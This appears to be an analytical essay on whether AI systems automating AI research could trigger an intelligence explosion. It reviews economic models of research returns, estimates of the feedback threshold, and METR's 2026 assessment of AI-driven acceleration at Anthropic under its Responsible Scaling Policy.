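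The index could also understate progress, because an important new skill may hardly affect it if most of its tests measure older ones. Learning an unfamiliar environment without instructions could be such a skill, and it would matter a great deal for replacing human researchers. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are good evidence that AI systems became much better at that test within six months. Showing a jump in general capability would require scores on many other tests to rise well above their own trends at about the same time, including on tests that developers hadn't seen or trained for.

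## Models of the feedback threshold in AI research

Economists had measured research effort and progress separately, as Bostrom's equation requires, for computer chips, crops and medicines. In the last few years, they and AI researchers have tried to do the same for AI software. They mainly want to know what would happen if AI systems took over improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same.

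### The basic model

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning everything that makes AI better or cheaper to run without extra chips, such as training methods, data and code. Let E be research effort, measured roughly as a number of equally good researchers. Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

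Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) · E^λ. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, the growth rate falls as A rises.

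Now suppose that AI does all the research. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, effort is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where the constant c depends on the number of chips. The growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates by itself. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β, so the threshold is r = 1.

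Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes with these values and with two lower values of λ. Every column starts at Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent pace of software progress, a rate that would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant.

| Doubling of A | λ = 1.40 (r = 1.39) | λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | λ = 0.80 (r = 0.79) |
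|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2nd | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 3rd | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 5th | 1.3 | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| 10th | 0.3 | 4.5 | 18.0 |

With λ = 1.40, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite in the formula after less than 17 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 15 months, when A has grown about 370-fold. Chan and colleagues get 17 months for the same tenfold speed-up because they assume the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, even though progress is already accelerating during it. With λ = 0.80, each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last, so software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

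A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is unusually high, since models of this kind usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take 21 months instead of 15. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β.

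### Estimating r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains r with a single automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

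Human researchers face the same problem, so people can estimate r before AI takes over the work. While software quality (A) and research effort (E) both grow at steady rates, β times A's growth rate must equal λ times E's, or growth would speed up or slow down. So r is A's growth rate divided by E's. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year and software efficiency about 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.86 and 0.92, and dividing the second by the first gives an r of 1.07.

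Researchers at Epoch AI did much of the earlier work. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI research in 2025. Chan and colleagues took their λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's averages. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another estimate in 2025. The table gives the figures Tadepalli collected, along with his own.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
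|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The estimates also aren't very independent, since most of them rely on Epoch's data, and Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

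Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They start from estimates like those in the table and raise them, because the data mostly cover how much compute developers need to train a model to a given level. Improvements made after training and new abilities might each double r. But Eth and Davidson also think r would be lower if the number of chips stayed fixed, and their best guess for that case is about 0.5 to 2. This second range applies to an explosion driven by software alone, and it runs from about half the threshold to about twice it.

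Research effort is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If the number of authors in a field grows by 20% a year but the number of people whose work actually helps it grows by 40%, the true r is only about half the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, if the number of people who help grows more slowly than the number of authors.

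The most awkward evidence comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI model designs with and without particular innovations. They report that software became about 6,900 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. All other changes account for a factor of only about 2.6 over the eleven years. Dividing the growth rate this implies by Tadepalli's growth rate for staff would give an r of about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, because developers who stopped adding chips would still have today's very large stock and could keep using ideas that work only at that scale. But if they found many of those ideas because the scale kept increasing, the historical r is a poor guide to a period when the scale stays fixed.

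### Tasks that resist automation

The basic model treats a large number of poor researchers as a substitute for a good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the basic model were right, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. In the model, AI progress increases both the share of tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli calls *capability*, and the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks, which he calls *efficiency*. The numbers of people and chips are fixed.

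Greater efficiency alone doesn't produce an explosion, because even when the automated tasks are almost free, the people who do the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. How much they limit it depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. The table uses his formula to show how far, at most, research output could rise above its human-only level with unlimited automated labour.

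| Share of tasks AI can do | No substitution between tasks | Tadepalli's main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

When the share of research tasks that AI can automate is fixed short of 100%, the possible speedup in research is limited, which is the core of the objection that some tasks will resist automation. The reply is that this limit rises with the share, so automation can sustain an acceleration without ever reaching 100% if it advances fast enough. Greater capability isn't enough to sustain the acceleration if each chip does no more work, because developers then have to spread the same automated labour over more tasks.

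An explosion therefore requires two ratios, one for each effect, to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is 1.07, as shown in the earlier table. For the capability ratio, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

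All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them, only the capability ratio in 37%, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

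The capability ratio may be too high. METR chose tasks on which it could time people, so its collection probably contains a smaller share of very long projects than real research does. If the share of long tasks is at the top of Tadepalli's range, the ratio falls to about 1.4. If tasks also can't substitute for one another at all, it falls to about 0.5. But the model may leave out some of the benefit of AI with better judgement than any human researcher, because it counts that benefit only as an efficiency gain on tasks that people could already do.

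Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several industries whose research helps one another. They find that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle lead to explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues accept this result but point out that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

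### How strong the loop is now

Even if r is above 1, the loop may not yet sustain itself, because r describes what happens once AI does all the research. People still do much of the work, so a 1% improvement in software now raises research effort by less than 1%. The loop sustains itself when r multiplied by this percentage increase in effort is above 1. If r is 1.39, a 1% improvement in software has to raise effort by at least 0.72%, so the loop could cross the threshold before automation is complete.

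Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the feedback loop into three links. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software. They multiply the strengths of these links. For example, if a 1% rise in each quantity raised the next by 0.8%, 0.5% and 1.5% respectively, each trip round the loop would return 60% of the original improvement (0.8 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.6).

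To apply this to real AI, they measure capability with Epoch's index. By their calculation, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came out. Over 17 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Astra, a 9% gain per point makes research about 4.3 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it almost 11 times as productive.

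Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, but they also see evidence that the gain per point is increasing. They call the estimate a rough calculation, and some of the figures they need aren't public. For example, they found no data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for research.

Naam also thinks the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but by a much larger margin. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be about 1.6 times as strong, while Naam puts the figure at five to ten times. In the microphone and loudspeaker analogy, Cunningham and colleagues' loop returns about 60% of the sound on each trip and eventually amplifies it two and a half times. Naam's returns only 10 to 20% and adds at most a quarter to the volume.

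Naam argues in part that real research is much harder for AI than tests suggest. In OpenAI's own records, its models completed without human help only 86% of the research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tests. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different. The records are good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, since an assistant that needs correcting can still save a researcher a lot of time.

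### Experiments need chips

Automated researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a million of them might all have to wait for the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't lead directly to a product.

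How much this matters depends on whether better ideas can replace experiments. Suppose people and chips contribute equally to research, so that doubling both doubles research effort. In a software explosion, the number of researchers rises but the number of chips doesn't. Doubling the researchers then raises effort by only about 41%, and r for researchers alone is half the value for both inputs together. If the estimates of r reflect both inputs, even the highest in the table, 1.89, would fall to about 0.95 for researchers alone. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so past data can't easily separate their contributions.

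Better software also reduces the computing that experiments need, as long as researchers can keep learning from models of the same size. If they can train a model of a given ability with half as much computing, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But developers will probably use the same efficiency gain to build a stronger model. If experiments then have to grow in proportion to that model, each one needs as much computing as before and the gain disappears. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this question, and Chan and colleagues take the limited data to mean that a software explosion would be ruled out if experiments have to grow in this way.

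Eth and Davidson argue that researchers could rely on small experiments instead. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. Automated researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop unpromising experiments early, and concentrate on prompts and software tools, which need little computing. These suggestions are plausible, but each saves a limited amount of computing, and an explosion needs the savings to continue. Predicting a large model's average error is also easier than discovering whether a new design still works when it is a thousand times bigger. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and ask for more data, which seems right. Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure how well researchers can replace chips was inconclusive.

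### Training time and the general condition

The basic equation assumes that every improvement starts helping immediately, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord works out what difference this delay makes.

He begins with a general rule for smooth growth. Take any formula in which the speed of progress depends only on A, and add up the time that each small gain takes, from the starting value of A upwards. If the total stays finite however far A rises, A reaches infinity at a finite date. In the basic model this happens exactly when r is above 1. (Ord himself uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. It gives nearly the same numbers as λ/β here only because β is close to 1.)

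Real AI research proceeds in cycles, since developers have to build and train each system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a cycle the *generation time*. If each cycle takes at least a day, for example, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. So A reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total, and the gains are large enough to push A past every limit. Cycles of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the last, would meet the first condition, because infinitely many fit into two years. Cycles of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and so on, where the nth takes 12/n months, would not, because their total grows without limit.

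If developers in the λ = 1.40 case can put their improvements to use only every three months, and research runs at a constant speed in between, software after a year is about 6.5 times better than at the start instead of 26 times. After two years, when the smooth formula has already reached infinity, the software is about 270 times better, including a 3.5-fold improvement in the last quarter. Three-month cycles cause a long delay, but progress still accelerates.

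Eth and Davidson reply that training times can shrink. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, developers can train three times faster and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a stronger model. They can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, progress can't become infinitely fast, but it could still become very fast. Training time seems likely to slow an explosion, whereas a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent one.

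### What crossing r = 1 does not imply

Crossing the threshold doesn't imply that progress will be fast. If λ were 1.02 and β were 1.01, r would be just above 1 and each doubling would take 99.3% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would take about 49 years to become ten times as fast. Software would have to double 332 times along the way, which is almost certainly more than physics allows.

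Progress can also be fast below the threshold. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and software quality first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold within a year even though progress keeps slowing. The fast start could come from the size of the automated workforce alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers. Replacing them with millions could greatly speed up research whatever the value of r, so a burst of progress just after full automation wouldn't show that the loop had become self-sustaining.

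The threshold also does not determine how far progress goes. As software approaches the best that a given stock of chips can support, r has to fall, and it reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability, but nobody knows where it is.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an acceleration that ends much sooner, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the chips, and AI makes one stage 100 times more efficient. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other stage needs as many chips as before. Similarly, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. In both cases the loop might sustain itself for a while and then stop.

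An acceleration might also be confined to some abilities. AI can test a change to its own code in minutes and learn from the result, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. In her Planned Obsolescence essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. People who agree that AI will soon automate the intellectual part of that work still disagree about whether a year would then bring slightly more progress than it does now or centuries' worth.

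An r below 1 for software wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes further loops in which AI designs better chips or automates the factories that make them. Davidson has estimated that r for computing hardware was historically about 7, though this may be too high, and it counts all research spending rather than labour alone. Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. These loops could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but they would be slower because a new chip factory takes years to build.

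## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the strength of the feedback loop partly from AI engineers' reports of their own speed. METR had much better access for a study it published in November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

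Concluding from this that an intelligence explosion has begun would mix up three claims: that progress is faster, that AI is the cause, and that the loop sustains itself. Progress can speed up because a company hires more researchers. AI can also speed it up while the loop stays below the threshold for sustaining itself.

### Time horizons and capabilities indexes

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It had plenty in early 2025, when the leading models nearly always succeeded at tasks that take a person under four minutes and rarely succeeded at those that take over four hours. By spring 2026, METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the leading models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from other test scores that Claude Mythos Preview would have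 a horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task takes a person 30 hours.

If a collection has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, solving three of them instead of two raises a model's success rate in that range from 40% to 60%, so one task can move it across the 50% mark. Requiring a higher success rate helps for a while because it gives a shorter horizon. In the figures Todd used, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%.

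A capabilities index takes longer to saturate than a single test because it combines many tests. Epoch AI's index combines 37. A statistical procedure gives each test a difficulty and each model a score, so that higher-scoring models do better on harder tests. This ranks models fairly well, but the size of a point is arbitrary.

Whether AI progress has sped up depends on how much improvement each point on a test represents. If, for example, a company's best score rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, its pace has risen by 90% if all the points represent equal improvement. If each of the later points represents only 60% as much improvement, the pace has risen by just 14%. The test results may not show which scale is right, because both can fit them about equally well.

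### Self-reports and AI's share of the work

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them, but Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much more productive AI had made them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to separate speed (how long tasks take) from value (what a person's team or managers would find valuable). For example, a researcher might make twelve charts in the time one used to take, but the team may have needed only two.

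Experiments rely less on opinion than surveys do. METR had developers do some tasks with AI and others without, and compared the times. But METR (2026) reported in a February update that the experiment was systematically missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help a lot, and probably also the developers keenest to use AI. Its estimate of the speedup was therefore likely to be too low, whereas survey estimates tend to be too high.

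Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individual researchers overstates how much it speeds up progress. If AI makes 60% of a researcher's work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher works only 2.2 times as fast overall. The experiments may then have to wait for chips. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff said that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold gain would less than double the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true gain at closer to 1.6-fold, which by Todd's estimate would speed up progress about 1.2-fold.

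Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes surveying employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about the question, but they may also have stronger expectations about the answer.

The amount of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research, though it is easier to count. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used the growth in code to estimate an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. METR noted that this could be too high because AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same function, and some of the code may be worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. Suppose a researcher's output rises from 100 lines a day to 400. If the new code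 is twice as wordy, it is equivalent to 200 old lines. If half of that is worth only a tenth of its normal value, the total is equivalent to 110 old lines, a gain of 10%.

AI's share of research has a similar weakness. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% is a share of the time the work used to take, and people do the rest at their old speed, the research overall can go at most 35% faster, even if Claude's part takes no time.

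### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for developing AI, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of meeting it. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of improvement doubles, so that one year brings the progress expected from "two years at baseline".

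To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Under the policy, doubling the pace of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting such a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one.

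This threshold is a choice, like the pass mark in an exam. An earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, measured the doubling in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The newer wording covers progress more broadly but leaves more room to argue about how to measure it.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought was of little use for judging the risk, because it was small, with coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

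METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see.

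By August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

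Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate, but readers would be unlikely to guess how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

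### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but didn't ask to try the models.

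The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, so these tests distinguish less well between the newest models.

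METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They limited the claim to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can mark. It is less certain that messier work has sped up as much.

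The public can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

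His second reason is partly convincing, because a precise account of what sped up the research would help anyone trying to copy it. But it doesn't obviously apply to every number METR had to leave out, and a company about to sell shares to the public had other reasons to choose carefully what it disclosed.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion on how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, Anthropic dropped the planned check. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should on such an important question, though none of this is a strong reason to distrust the 1.9 figure.

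### One step or a steeper slope

If scores rise 1.9 times as much as usual in one year, that could be a lasting change of pace or a one-time jump. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and this year they rise by 19. Either one unusually good model added 9 points once, or the pace has increased to 19 points a year. We can't tell which until the next year, when scores would rise by another 10 points in the first case and another 19 in the second.

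Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected the acceleration but concedes that the public models alone are consistent with the first reading, in which progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise kept the same pace. Todd had pointed out in the spring that Mythos was a single data point and that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of compute to train it, either of which could plausibly explain such a jump.

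The evidence for a steeper slope comes from models that Anthropic did not release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. METR thought these models made a lasting change more plausible. That is reasonable, but three models within about four months are a short record for judging a change in slope.

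The size of the acceleration also depends on whose earlier progress serves as the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the leaders. A company that was behind can improve faster than the field for a while, even if the field has barely sped up.

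There is fairly good evidence that progress across the whole field accelerated earlier. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures had sped up relative to a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Two separate trends fit best, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast, though Epoch couldn't determine the exact rate. A new training method seems to explain this acceleration, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research.

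### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the change of pace. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so growth at the same rate could explain continued progress but not the change. METR saw figures for the compute used in each kind of training and concluded that compute growth hadn't sped up.

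That leaves other causes, including hiring. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding may not contradict METR's, because METR excluded only training compute, and a company's spending also pays for staff, data and experiments.

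In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by 0.72, to about 1.7. The other causes alone would have raised it to 1.18, so Anthropic's current pace is only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI. The table shows both calculations for METR's range, its confidence interval and its central estimate, assuming in each case that AI caused 80% of the increase.

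| Overall acceleration | Old pace plus AI's part of the increase | Pace with AI divided by pace without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.06 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.14 |

Whether the pace has "doubled" therefore depends on the definition. The acceleration must reach 2 if the overall pace has to double, 2.25 if AI alone has to add as much as the entire old pace, and about 2.67 if the pace with AI has to be twice the pace without it. The central estimate is below all three thresholds, but the confidence interval includes them. The 80% share of the increase attributed to AI is also only a guess. If AI caused half of the increase, the 1.72 falls to 1.45.

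Anthropic's policy requires AI to cause only a substantial part of the doubling, which is a reason to compare 1.9 with 2. But the policy also requires a comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If that means the old pace, the threshold was within the margin of error in October. If it means the pace the larger staff of 2026 would achieve without AI, the relevant figure is 1.6, which is clearly below 2. Comparing with the fastest earlier progress could lower the figure further if the period before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR acknowledges it may have been.

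Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' study with the policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. In late September, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the *system card* for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on tests and risks that accompanies a model. It had not designated any model as exceeding the threshold. Given the published numbers, Cotra's conclusion is defensible but not clearly right. She may be relying partly on the clause that allows expectations to count.

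Anthropic soon used that clause. In a 2 November filing for its share sale, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. A day later, it told investors in a new filing that it had determined the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models.

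Zinner points out that these two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the future of the whole research effort. It makes sense for a safety rule to count expectations, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But this makes the determination almost impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. McCandlish had promised a report with the company's analysis within weeks, and the filing also promised further reports.

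### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam has since repeated his comparison of AI tests with real research, using newer data. In November, OpenAI updated its records of how often its models complete tasks of different lengths, and Google had released similar figures with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates that the success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the models used.

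For comparison, he converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with about every five points. This gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their real figures. He also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's earlier trend would predict.

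Part of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field may finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google assumed such experts in their timing, the gap could shrink to a factor of three or four. The rule for converting index scores is also an extrapolation, so some of the error may come from that rule and not from METR's tests.

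The slow growth is a more serious problem for forecasts of an explosion, because a difference in how people time tasks should affect June and October equally and so wouldn't explain it. But the success rate may be rising more slowly than ability if staff who see AI succeed at simple jobs start giving it harder ones of the same length. Researchers could check this by giving new models a fixed sample of old tasks.

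Naam's figures are evidence against treating a rise on an index as an equal rise in the ability to do research. They don't refute METR's figures, because the two sets come from different companies and Naam's measure work that AI does alone, while METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing records like OpenAI's.

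### Whether the loop sustains itself

None of these measurements shows that the loop has crossed the threshold. If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.6, a loop far from sustaining itself could eventually produce the same effect. It would need to return only about 38% of each improvement, because a steady push would add up to 1.6 times its original size (1 + 0.38 + 0.14 and so on). The real loop could be stronger, since new models take months to affect research and the full amplification may not have arrived yet.

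METR's study of Anthropic couldn't test the condition directly. Anthropic's chips and staff kept growing, so nobody observed how its models would affect progress with those inputs held fixed. The condition that r is above 1 is even further from what METR observed, because it concerns research that AI does entirely by itself. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change.

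METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge whether METR missed something.

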